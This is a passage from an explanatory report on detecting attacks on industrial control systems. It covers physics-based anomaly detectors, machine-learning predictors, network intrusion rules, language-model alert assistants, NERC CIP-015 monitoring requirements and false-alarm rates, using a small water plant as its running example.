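The method is harder to apply to a refinery or a power grid, where there may be hundreds of dangerous combinations of temperature, pressure and flow, and many safety systems are themselves computers. The attackers behind Triton targeted one of these systems. Engineers may have to add mechanical relief valves or separate electrical relays, each of which costs money, needs maintenance and could stop production needlessly. Steffenson argues that redesign has become more competitive as constant digital defence gets more expensive, but gives no figures. He also admits that companies have strong short-term reasons to stay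 as connected as possible, and that resilience is nearly impossible to value until a plant needs it.

A frontier model could help with the analysis by reading the plant's drawings and control programs, listing the ways commands might combine to cause harm, and testing proposed changes in a simulation. Engineers who know the plant would have to check the list, since a model that misses one dangerous combination would leave them with false confidence. Installation would take about as long as it does now. At the small water plant, an electrician could probably fit the second float and the timer in a day, much less time than the utility might wait for a patch.

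## Detecting anomalies in the physical process

The two floats and the timer would stop an attacker from emptying the tank or burning out the pump, but they would not alert the staff to the attempt. An intruder could falsify readings for weeks, study how the staff react and look for something the engineers forgot to protect. Anomaly detection is meant to raise an alarm before the intruder finds it.

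### Why physics helps the defender

A false water level is harder to disguise than a false customer balance in an office database, because the level depends on other things that the plant measures. When the pump is running and the town is drawing its usual 20 cubic metres an hour, the water must rise 3.3 centimetres a minute. If the screen shows it falling, the reading contradicts the pump's motor current and the flow in the pipes. Temperature, flow and heater power constrain one another similarly in a heated vessel.

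A single sensor often gives too little information to expose a false reading. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) proves this for a simple case. If a water-level reading steps up by 4 centimetres and stays there, the water may have risen, or the sensor may have started to read 4 centimetres too high. Both produce the same readings, apart from random noise that has the same distribution in each case. No test that uses only that sensor's readings can tell the two apart better than chance.

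Limits on how fast the process can change help detect large sensor errors, such as a sudden jump in a tank's level reading that the pump could not have produced. To detect smaller errors, the plant needs a second way to measure how fast the level is changing, such as flow meters on the pipes. If the level sensor drifts, its reading moves away from the level calculated from the flows. This gap grows in proportion to time, while the random error in the summed flows grows only with the square root of time, so even a slow drift eventually becomes detectable.

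Klymenko tested this on simulated events in a tank and a heated vessel. With the level or temperature reading alone, the method traced only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the sensor and misclassified 176 as real changes in the process. When it also had a rate measurement, it got 198 of 213 right. But none of the simulated faults affected the rate measurement. That may not hold in a real plant, because an attacker who can falsify the level reading may be able to tamper with the flow meters too.

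### From a normal day to an alarm

Most detectors work the same way. Engineers record the plant while it runs normally and use the recording to build or check a model that predicts the next reading. The detector subtracts each prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, adds up the residuals over time, and raises an alarm when the total gets too large.

At the small water plant, the predictor can be one line of arithmetic. It takes the last reported level and adds the change the flows should cause in the next minute, a rise of 3.3 centimetres with the pump on or a fall of 1.7 centimetres with it off. For now, it assumes the town always uses 20 cubic metres an hour.

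The residuals are never exactly zero, because the surface ripples and demand varies from minute to minute. Suppose their average size in a normal week is 0.5 centimetres, with an occasional 3. A detector that raised an alarm at any single residual above 1.5 centimetres would go off all day, and one that waited for 4 centimetres would miss a smaller discrepancy that never went away. *Stateful* tests avoid this problem by keeping track of past residuals. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the most popular one, the cumulative-sum rule:

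*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *δ*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *τ*

Here *S*ₜ is the running total at step *t*, which starts at zero, and *r*ₜ is the absolute value of the residual. Subtracting the allowance *δ* at every step keeps ordinary residuals from building up. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative when residuals are small, because a negative total would delay the next alarm. The threshold is *τ*, and the total returns to zero after an alarm.

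In this example, *δ* is 0.8 centimetres, *τ* is 5, and an attacker wants to overfill the tank. The pump has just started, with the water 2 metres deep. The attacker makes the reported level rise by 1.5 centimetres a minute instead of 3.3, so the PLC will keep the pump running long after the water has passed 3 metres.

| Minute | Real depth (cm) | Predicted reading (cm) | Reported reading (cm) | Residual (cm) | Running total *S* (cm) |
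|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203.3 | 203.3 | 201.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 206.7 | 204.9 | 203.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 210.0 | 206.4 | 204.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 213.3 | 207.9 | 206.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 216.7 | 209.5 | 207.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 220.0 | 211.0 | 209.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the sixth step, when the total first exceeds 5. The water is then at 2.2 metres and would take another 45 minutes to reach the float switch.

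A steady residual *r* raises the alarm at the first step *n* for which *n*(*r* − *δ*) > *τ*. A residual of 1.3 centimetres takes 11 minutes to raise it, and one of 6 centimetres takes one minute. A residual of 0.8 centimetres or less never raises it, so a patient attacker could avoid detection by staying within that limit. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) sets the allowance *δ* and the threshold *τ* by examining past residuals. It also describes keeping a separate total for each measurement, so that an alarm gives some idea of where to look.

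Predicting from the last reported level detects a constant false offset only briefly. If the attacker adds 4 centimetres to the reading once and leaves it there, the running total jumps to 3.2. The next prediction then starts from the false level, so the residual disappears and the total shrinks to zero in four minutes while the reading stays wrong. The predictor could instead calculate the level from the flows alone, but if an outlet meter read 1 cubic metre an hour too low, that calculation would be 5 centimetres out after an hour. Klymenko's method combines the two at each one-second step, giving the level calculated from the flows a weight of 99.5% and the new reading 0.5%. A false offset therefore stands out for a few minutes before the estimate catches up with it.

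### Choosing a predictor

Predicting the behavior of a plant with hundreds of sensors takes more than one line of arithmetic, and much of the AI research in this area aims to build better predictors. Many papers use recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a small working purification plant with 51 sensors and actuators. Its 2015 recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

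Engineers can write a *physical model* from known equations, as in the tank example, or state *invariants*, rules that should always hold, such as that water flows through the inlet pipe whenever the pump's motor draws current. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that physical models suit systems that closely follow the laws of physics, and that building them takes a strong understanding of the system. Physical models need little or no training data. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) builds its rules into a digital twin, a software copy of the process, and does no training. But such a model can't detect changes in anything its equations leave out. For example, a model of water volumes wouldn't detect an attacker changing the chlorine dose at the water plant.

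*Principal component analysis* (PCA) learns which measurements normally move together. If the net flow into the tank were plotted against the change in its depth for every minute of a normal month, the points would fall close to a straight line. PCA finds that line from the data without knowing the tank's floor area, and it can find such relationships among dozens of sensors at once. A reading far from the usual pattern gets a large residual. The method needs little computing power, and process industries have used it for decades. It needs a recording that covers the plant's normal conditions, and it works best when the relationships are roughly linear. It ignores the order of readings unless engineers add earlier ones as extra inputs, so it can miss old readings that an attacker replays as a set.

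*Autoencoders* are neural networks that compress a set of readings into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct the originals. After training on normal data, they should reconstruct normal readings well and unusual ones badly. They can learn curved relationships that PCA misses, but they need examples of every way the plant normally runs. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that training on such varied data creates a "Blind Spot", because a model that accepts the normal readings for several products also accepts subtle anomalies in any one of them. It proposes limiting what the model learns to one product at a time.

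*Recurrent networks* read measurements in sequence and predict the next ones. At the water plant, such a network could learn that the water level starts to fall when it reaches 3 metres and that demand peaks at breakfast. It needs a long, clean recording to learn from, and it can miss patterns longer than its memory. Its predictions also depend on recent readings, which an attacker may already have falsified.

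*Graph networks* learn which devices help to predict one another. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) treats each sensor, pump and valve in SWaT as a point in a graph. Its network uses attention, the weighting mechanism central to *transformers*, first to pick out the important moments in the last minute of readings and then to find the six other devices most relevant to each one. It uses these to reconstruct each device's reading, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

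Without a map of the plant, the network linked pumps and valves that behaved alike but were far apart and had no causal connection. Adding a simple map of the treatment stages removed these links. The researchers warn that relying too heavily on such a map can also suppress real connections between distant parts of the plant.

*Causal methods* try to learn the direction of influence, for example that the pump changes the level and not the reverse. The computation they need rises steeply with the number of sensors. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, using recordings from a sodium test loop with 143 channels and from a simulated chemical plant. The causal methods could handle only 20 to 30 channels, and one failed to finish learning from 20 channels within half an hour. A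 detector may miss an attack that disturbs an instrument it does not monitor.

*Time-series foundation models* are pretrained on large collections of measurements from many fields, so a utility could in principle use one without training it further. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google's TimesFM on SWaT in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*. The model forecast each sensor's readings from its previous 100. The forecast error spiked when an attack began and when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between, because once all 100 readings came from the attack, the model forecast more of the attack. PCA did much better because it compared the readings with a fixed model of normal operation.

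Uray and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, so their result may not apply to every foundation model. They cite an earlier study that got good results by feeding the output of a different model, Chronos, into a separate detector. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) reports more success with TimesFM itself on a simulated power grid, using it as a second detector alongside one based on a physical model. In both TimesFM studies, though, the model forecasts each sensor separately, so it could learn the tank's sawtooth pattern but not that the pump causes it.

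Researchers are also trying language models, usually in a limited role. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) first applies simple rules to features such as slopes and how often a pump switches, and uses a language model only when the rules give no answer. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, the language model explains alarms after they are raised and has no effect on detection. Limiting the model's role seems sensible, since *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) found that a language model's alerts on SWaT were sensitive to ordinary variation in the process data.

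A more complex predictor is not always better, and no single predictor detects everything. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the traces that attacks leave in measurements into drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and excessive switching. Staff may need to shut the process down immediately after a spike, while a slow drift may only require recalibration over several hours.

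Each detector suits some of these patterns better than others. Blakely tested one that scores how quickly readings change. It did no better than chance when an attacker shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. It ranked sensors that an attacker had frozen at one value as less suspicious than healthy ones, because their readings didn't change at all. PCA and an autoencoder easily detected the frozen sensors, since the values were far from their usual levels. A plant should therefore combine detectors that measure different things, and two that need little computing power may be enough for each to catch what the other misses.

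### Tracing an alarm to a device

When an alarm sounds, the staff need to know which device to check. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes an attack on a water plant in which someone holds a tank's level sensor at a constant low reading until the tank overflows. The level sensor is the cause, but its false reading also affects the pumps and flows.

Suspecting the device with the largest residual, the obvious method, performed poorly when Fung and colleagues tested it with five detectors on 156 manipulations from three datasets. An earlier study had found that the method worked for eight of ten attacks on SWaT, but it left out the dataset's other 22 attacks.

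One reason is that the effects of an attack spread. When attackers manipulated a pressure sensor in SWaT, Koistinen and colleagues' network raised the alarm because of a flow meter in a distant part of the plant. For 15 of the 20 alarms on the sensor data, the network identified the right device or one directly affected. It got the chain of cause and effect at least partly right for 12.

Fung and colleagues found that machine-learning methods for tracing alarms to their source beat a simple ranking of residuals only if they analysed the moment the anomaly began. Detectors often raise the alarm immediately, when there is little evidence, or much later, when other devices have reacted. Small manipulations of devices with a few fixed states, such as a pump that is either on or off, were the hardest to trace. Combining several tracing methods worked better than using any one of them.

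Newer methods test whether a sensor is the source of an anomaly by changing its data. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces one sensor's recent readings with its typical value and recalculates the anomaly score. If the score drops sharply, that sensor may be the source. The paper warns that this shows what influenced the model, which may not be the physical cause. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) also scores interactions between devices, which common tracing methods often overlook. Hidden common causes are another difficulty, according to *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025). On a hot day, for instance, the water temperature and the town's demand for water both rise, although neither causes the other.

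Even a recent method often fails to identify the devices that an attacker manipulated. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for 36 SWaT attacks, and in 14 of them the method's top three candidates included none of the manipulated devices.

After finding the right device, defenders still have to determine whether it is faulty or under attack. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) examined this problem in a simulated oilfield. The system detected attacks fastest, after a median of 1.7 hours compared with 7.3 for faults, but when it raised the alarm it labelled only 42% of them as attacks and the rest as faults or weather effects. Under the study's assumed costs, acting on the system's best guess cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as a possible attack.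 Having an analyst review the alarms cost less than either, and waiting six hours before deciding cost the least.

The small water plant can't wait that long because its tank could run dry first. Its staff should treat the detector's suspects as places to look.

### When normal operation changes

On a hot afternoon, the town may use 35 cubic metres an hour because people are watering their gardens. The water level in the tank then rises 1.25 centimetres a minute more slowly than predicted, or falls that much faster. The running total grows by 0.45 centimetres a minute, so the detector raises a false alarm every 12 minutes until demand falls. Raising *δ* to 1.5 centimetres would stop these alarms, but the attack in the table would then take 17 minutes to detect on an ordinary afternoon instead of six. Fitting a meter to the outlet and using the measured demand in the prediction would be better.

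Other changes, such as ageing sensors, replaced pumps and altered set points, are harder to correct for. Researchers call a lasting change in normal behaviour *concept drift*, though some reserve the term for changes in how the measurements relate to one another. Koistinen and colleagues trained their network on SWaT's 2015 recording and ran it on normal data from 2017. It raised three or four false alarms an hour, repeatedly from the same few sensors.

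Raising the alarm threshold to suit the 2017 data kept false alarms under control in both 2017 and 2019, but the network could no longer detect the 2019 attacks effectively. Training a new network on the 2017 data did not solve this. The researchers suspect that the plant's configuration had changed, so the relationships between devices no longer matched those the networks had learned.

Retraining more often also carries a risk, because a change in the data may be the start of an attack. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls this "drift-anomaly ambiguity". While a plant moves from one normal pattern to another, its readings look like a mixture of the two, and an algorithm that uses only the readings may not distinguish the change from a real anomaly. Staff can often find out which it is by checking a maintenance record or making a phone call.

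### Three reasons a detector fails

When a detector performs badly, engineers need to know what to fix. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, separate three possible problems:

- **An outdated reference.** The detector compares residuals with an old picture of normal operation, as when it still expects the town's spring demand in July.
- **Weak evidence.** The attack hardly affects the residuals, as when someone changes the chlorine dose and the detector monitors only water levels.
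- **A badly set threshold.** The residuals do distinguish attacks from normal operation, but the alarm level is in the wrong place.

They studied five detectors on SWaT and two other recordings, WADI from a water distribution testbed and HAI from a testbed that combines real equipment with simulation. For each detector, they kept the original residuals and calculated a score:

*e* = ½ (*r* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*)

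Here *r* is the list of residuals at one moment. The reference consists of *μ*, the list of their normal averages, and *Σ*, which describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. With a single sensor, the score is half the square of the number of standard deviations between the residual and its normal average. A 2-centimetre residual therefore scores higher on a steady sensor than on a noisy one.

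To check whether the reference was outdated, the researchers took the median score for each hour of the new recording, then the median of those hourly medians. They divided this by half the number of residuals, the average score expected if the reference still fits. They kept the reference if the ratio was below 3 and considered updating it if the ratio was above 10. For GDN, a graph network, the ratio on SWaT was about 8,700.

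They then tried different remedies on SWaT. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of attack readings that the detector flagged, and the second is the share of normal readings it flagged by mistake. The original threshold should have flagged about 1% of normal readings. The moving threshold follows the scores of roughly the previous 12 hours.

| Detector | Original reference and threshold | Original reference, moving threshold | Updated reference, moving threshold |
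|---|---|---|---|
| GDN (graph network) | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet (graph network) | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD (transformer) | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF (neural network with a statistical filter) | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo (process rules learned from data) | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

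With the original settings, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings, so their high detection figures are weak evidence that they can tell attacks from normal operation. NSIBF's main problem was the threshold, because the moving threshold removed most of its false alarms and kept most of its detections. GDN also needed an updated reference, because with the moving threshold alone it still raised too many false alarms and missed most of the attack readings.

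TranAD's scores were no higher overall for attack readings than for normal readings, whichever reference the researchers used, so no threshold could have separated the two well. One long attack explains part of this, since the scores improved when the researchers left it out of the evaluation.

Updating a reference that still works can make a detector worse. GeCo performed well with its original settings, but after the update it flagged only 5.2% of attack readings. SWaT includes an attack that lasts ten hours, and the updated references came from a moving 12-hour window, so by the end of the attack most of the supposedly normal data came from the attack. The researchers tried pausing updates whenever alarms were unusually frequent, which fixed the problem for FuSAGNet but not for TranAD or GeCo.

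Updating only the references that failed the check worked best overall. Across the 15 combinations of detector and recording, an attack reading scored higher than a normal one 81% of the time on average, compared with 75% when the researchers never updated the references and 76% when they always did. But the check used each recording in full, including later data a working plant would not have yet. It also did poorly on short batches from a distillation plant, where updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings it marked.

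A utility could make updates to its anomaly detector safer by first checking its sensors by hand, so that the detector does not learn false readings as normal.

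## Detecting intrusions on the control network

Process residuals stay normal while an intruder only copies files or reads the PLC's settings. To catch an intruder at that stage, defenders have to look at the plant's network traffic and its engineering computers.

### What defenders can see

At the small water plant, the PLC, operator screen, historian and engineer's workstation connect to one network switch, a box that passes messages between them. Each message carries the addresses of the sender and receiver, a command (such as reading a value, writing one or loading a new program) and often the value itself. Most industrial protocols don't encrypt these messages, so monitoring software that understands the protocol can read the commands as easily as an intruder could. Encrypting the traffic would make the plant safer, but the monitoring software could then read less of it unless the plant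 gave it the keys.

*Passive monitoring* copies the traffic and sends nothing to the equipment, so it gives the PLC no extra work. Engineers can set the switch to copy every message to a spare port, where a monitoring computer records it, or they can fit a tap, a device that copies the signal on a cable. Sending nothing is safer because some industrial devices malfunction when they receive unexpected queries, as the robot arm did when someone scanned its network. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* warns that IT tools for listing devices often rely on this kind of scanning.

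Passive monitoring also misses devices that never send anything and laptops plugged directly into the PLC, which bypass the switch. Some products therefore query devices as well. Dragos (2026) describes its platform as combining passive monitoring with "safe active collection", though a plant with a 20-year-old PLC should test these queries on a spare first.

A plant cannot detect some of an attacker's preparation. The intruders in the August warning about Siemens controllers looked up exposed PLCs in databases that internet-scanning companies had already compiled. The consultancy 1898 & Co. points out that these lookups send no traffic from the attacker to the plant. At that stage, a utility can only check which of its devices are visible from the internet.

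The engineering workstations provide different evidence, such as who logged in, which programs ran and whether anyone connected a USB drive. A write command may look the same on the network whether the engineer's software or an intruder's script sent it, but the workstation's log may show that a script was running. NSA recommends letting only approved programs run on these workstations and logging the time and source of every connection from the PLC programming software.

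### One command and three kinds of rule

Suppose the PLC is set to stop the pump at a depth of 3 metres. At 2.40 on a Wednesday morning, it receives a command to increase that depth to 3.9 metres, which is above the float switch. Three kinds of rule could raise an alarm.

A *signature* describes known malicious activity, such as a sequence of bytes from an attack tool or an internet address that attackers have used before. When a specific signature matches, the alarm is usually right and identifies the tool. But signatures miss tools that nobody has described yet, and AI helps attackers rewrite their tools quickly. The scripts in the Siemens warning rely on a public software library that legitimate programs also use, so a signature for the library alone would flag those programs too.

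A *permitted list* describes what may happen, and anything else raises an alarm. The water plant's list could be four lines long:

- The historian may read from the PLC at any time.
- The operator screen may read at any time and change the upper set point to between 2.5 and 3.2 metres.
- The workstation may do the same and load programs, but only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.
- Nothing else may contact the PLC.

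The 2.40 command violates this list whichever computer sent it, because 3.9 metres is too high. The list needs no training data, and staff can see why each alarm went off. But someone has to write it and keep it up to date, which is hard at a plant that doesn't know what equipment it has. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) summarises a Honeywell survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders, in which 88% called their programmes mature but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment.

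To build a *learned baseline*, software records the traffic for several weeks. It then scores each new message by how unusual it is. Nobody has to write the rules, and the software may pick up combinations that an engineer would not think to list. But an unusual command may be legitimate, and if an intruder is active during the recording, the software learns the intruder's traffic as normal.

| What happens | Signature | Permitted list | Learned baseline |
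|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown computer sends the command with a known attack tool | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| An unknown computer sends it with a newly written script | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| An intruder sends it from the workstation with the engineer's login | No alarm | Alarm | Probably an alarm, because of the hour |
| The same intruder only reads the PLC's settings, in the afternoon | No alarm | No alarm | Probably no alarm |
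| The real engineer sends it during an emergency repair | No alarm | False alarm | Probably a false alarm |

The permitted list does best here, but this plant has only four computers and one pump. A refinery's list might need thousands of lines, and its engineers would probably want software to learn a first draft from the traffic, which they would then correct by hand.

### Routine traffic and rare commands

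CISA's point that control networks do much the same thing every day applies mainly to messages between machines. If the historian reads the PLC once a second, it sends about 2.6 million requests in 30 days. Software can learn the interval, size and order of the messages precisely from this traffic, so a new computer that contacts the PLC stands out immediately.

An office is much less regular, because people visit new websites and install new programs all the time. If 20 office computers each contacted 50 new addresses a day, a rule against new connections would raise 1,000 alarms a day. At the water plant, the same rule might go off once a month, when a technician brings in a laptop. (These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.)

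The commands that could do the most damage are less regular because people send them, and only occasionally. Suppose the workstation wrote to the PLC 40 times last quarter, always in the daytime. If 7% of legitimate writes happened at night, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 40 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The recording is therefore consistent with about 11 legitimate night-time writes a year, each of which would cause a false alarm. An engineer could settle this in a minute by saying who is allowed to change settings at night. It is best to use learned baselines for the routine traffic and written rules for the few commands that could empty or overflow the tank.

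### Intruders who look like staff

An intruder with a stolen login is harder to detect. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compromised logins shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited kind of incident in this year's SANS survey, at 31% each.

If such an intruder uses the engineer's workstation and its programming software, the commands come from the right address in the right format. Defenders then have to rely on the commands' timing, order and values. An intruder may read every part of the PLC's memory before changing anything, but so may a new engineer. A patient intruder who works in office hours and keeps to ordinary values could go unnoticed for a long time.

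A phone call to the engineer can establish whether they sent the command. Some PLCs also have a key switch that blocks program changes until a person at the cabinet turns it, so the intruder would need help from someone on site.

### What the Siemens advisory tells defenders to look for

Most of the signs of compromise in advisory AA26-231A, NSA's August warning, need only a written list and a log to compare with it.

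| Sign | What a plant needs to spot it |
|---|---|
| A connection from a computer that engineers don't use | A list of engineering workstations |
| A connection from an unexpected country or network | A list of the addresses that vendors and contractors use |
| Activity outside working hours | A log with times, and the staff rota |
| A write command outside an agreed maintenance period | The maintenance schedule |
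| A configuration change with no work order | The work orders; a language model may help with the matching |
| One computer contacting many devices in turn, or repeatedly trying different connection settings | A counter |
| Software for controlling Siemens PLCs on an unapproved computer | A list of approved software for each computer |
| Unusual patterns in which parts of the PLC's memory someone reads | A baseline, which software can learn |
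| Connections timed more like a script than a person | The intervals between messages, or a learned baseline |

Detecting these signs doesn't strictly require AI. Machine learning could help with the last two, especially at a large plant, but even a simple calculation may reveal script-like timing, because a script can send requests at nearly equal intervals and a person usually can't.

The advisory also recommends monitoring products designed for industrial protocols and cites those from Claroty, Dragos and Nozomi as examples. For a small utility, the lists are the better place to start. They cost little, and without them a product's alarms would be hard to interpret. The utility also needs a log that an intruder can't easily erase. Many PLCs keep minimal logs, so a passive monitoring computer may provide the only good record.

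### What language models can add

The 2.40 command might set off a dozen alerts, starting with a remote login and ending with a strange water level. Conventional software can already group these by time and computer. A language model can also use written information, such as manuals, emails and maintenance notes.

A model could explain the command, for instance. The monitoring software may report only that a computer wrote a number to a certain memory location. Given the PLC's program and manual, the model could tell the technician on call that the pump will now run until the water reaches 3.9 metres. This would help a utility whose IT contractor has never worked with a PLC.

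A model could also look for a matching work order. An entry such as "Hill Road flush Tues night, raise cut-out first" may explain the command, but a keyword search would miss it because it shares no words with the alert. A wrong match is worse than no match because it gives staff a reason to ignore an attack, and a vague entry such as "adjust pump settings" could match almost any pump command. The model should therefore show the work order beside the alert, point out any differences in the person, date, device or value, and leave the decision to staff.

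Drafting detection rules seems the safest of these uses, because engineers would find many of the model's mistakes before relying on the rules. In the 2025 SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they had updated their detection rules in the past year because of new threat information (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). A model could turn an advisory like AA26-231A into draft rules for a particular product. Engineers could then run the rules on last month's traffic to count false alarms, and on a recording of a rehearsed attack, such as one run by PNNL's ALOHA, to see what they miss.

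Vendors already sell such assistants. Dragos added one called EmberAI to its monitoring platform in 2026. Dragos says analysts can ask it questions in plain language, and that it links alerts to devices, known flaws and the methods of known attackers, then helps write the incident summary. The company also promises that customers' data will stay in the customers' own systems and that a person will make the final decision. Those are sensible design choices, but the announcement includes no error rates or measured time savings.

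The most important error rate for an assistant that explains alerts is how often it dismisses a real intrusion. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, a language model reacted to ordinary process variation. That result is only a loose guide to how such an assistant would perform, because the model was detecting attacks itself rather than explaining other software's alerts.

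A buyer could test an assistant on old alerts whose causes are known, mixed with alerts from rehearsed attacks. The test would have to be fairly large, because an assistant that dismissed none of 30 attacks could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%. The buyer should also time analysts with and without the assistant, because checking its explanations takes time.

### The US grid's monitoring standard

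Of the US sectors covered here, only electricity has a detailed rule on this kind of monitoring. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that the regulator wanted a new standard because the existing ones concentrated on keeping intruders out of a protected network and did not require utilities to monitor traffic between devices inside it. Vendors and staff with authorised access could still bring in a threat.

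NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires utilities to collect data on traffic inside the protected network, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. They must keep the data on each anomaly until they have dealt with it, and protect the data from deletion or alteration. FERC originally asked every utility to develop a baseline of its traffic. The standard accepts a documented baseline as evidence, but also other methods, so a utility could probably comply without machine learning.

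FERC also found that the first version left out systems that control access, such as firewalls and door-badge servers. An attacker could take over one of these systems and then enter the protected network as a trusted user. A second version, CIP-015-2, adds them. According to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, NERC's board adopted CIP-015-2 on 17 June 2026 after 87% approval in an industry ballot. FERC approved it on 10 August, and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the following schedule.

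| Deadline | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Control systems at main and backup control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems for those centres; CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | Other medium-impact sites, such as some substations and power stations, including their engineering workstations |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems for those other sites |

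Texas RE, the regional grid reliability body in Texas, gives the same 2028 and 2030 dates for the first version. The other two dates come from Dragos, which sells products for meeting the standard.

NERC's *Implementation Plan* for the first version says the schedule is long partly because utilities may have to shut equipment down to install the monitoring, and because they need systems that can analyse large amounts of data. Starting with control centres is sensible because an intruder there could affect the most equipment. But the first deadline is 22 months away, at least three times as long as attackers have recently had to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones.

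The standard covers only systems that NERC classes as high-impact and medium-impact systems that computers outside the protected network can reach. Utilities with neither are exempt, and so is most local distribution equipment. Water plants are outside NERC's authority.

The evidence that regulation reduces the damage from attacks is weak. Christopher reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others in 2025 but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. However, only about 73 of the survey's 330 respondents had an incident, and only about six of those incidents (8%) posed a risk to safety or reliability, which is too few to compare regulated sites with others.

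### How many plants have monitoring

About half of industrial organisations have monitoring designed for OT. The SANS Institute's 2024 survey put the share at 52%, up from 33% in 2019. Christopher gives 49% for 2025, a small fall that could easily be chance. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in 46% of the environments it assessed, though its customers may not be typical and it has an interest in finding gaps.

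A detection tool may not cover the whole plant. Only 26% of the organisations with OT-specific detection in 2025 called it highly effective, or about 13% of all respondents. The SANS Institute notes that monitoring drops sharply closer to the machinery, at levels 2 and 1 of the Purdue Model, where the operator screens and PLCs are. Muncaster reports that only 13% of respondents to this year's survey claimed to see every stage of an attack across both IT and OT.

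These tools seem to help the plants that do have them. Zorz reports that dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of this year's incidents, more than any other method. Some incidents happened at plants without such a platform, so the share must be higher at plants that have one. Nobody knows how many intrusions went unnoticed, so the share of all intrusions that these platforms catch is unknown.

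The share of organisations reporting an incident rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. Part of the rise could come from plants monitoring better and so finding more incidents. But the share of incidents that defenders caught within 24 hours fell to 41%. Zorz puts the 2025 figure at more than half, but Christopher's own report for that year gives 49%. The 2025 sample included so few incidents that a fall of eight points may not mean much.

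Budget is the most common obstacle to better detection, named as the main barrier by 43% of this year's respondents. Staffing is another, and Muncaster reports that a third of organisations are turning to AI or automation to cover possible shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies in real time. That may help a large company whose analysts have too many alerts to read. The small water plant has nobody on duty at 2.40 in the morning, so it first needs a way to send the alarm to a technician's phone.

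## How well detectors perform and how often they raise false alarms

When a plant sends alarms to a technician's phone at night, the number of false alarms largely determines how long the technician keeps responding. Published scores are often a poor guide to that number because many come from recordings full of attacks or from scoring rules that make almost any detector look good.

### Why most alarms are false

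Suppose a detector at the small water plant checks once a minute whether the readings look normal. It flags 90% of the minutes during an attack and mistakenly flags 0.1% of normal minutes. The plant has one 30-minute attack a year.

| In one year | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attack minutes | 27 | 3 |
| 525,570 normal minutes | 526 | 525,044 |

The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of attack minutes that the detector flags, here 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal minutes it flags, here 0.1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged minutes that belong to an attack. That is 27 out of 553, or about 5%. The *F1 score* combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either of them is low:

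F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

This detector's F1 is 0.09. Its accuracy (the share of all minutes it judges correctly) is 99.9%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate.

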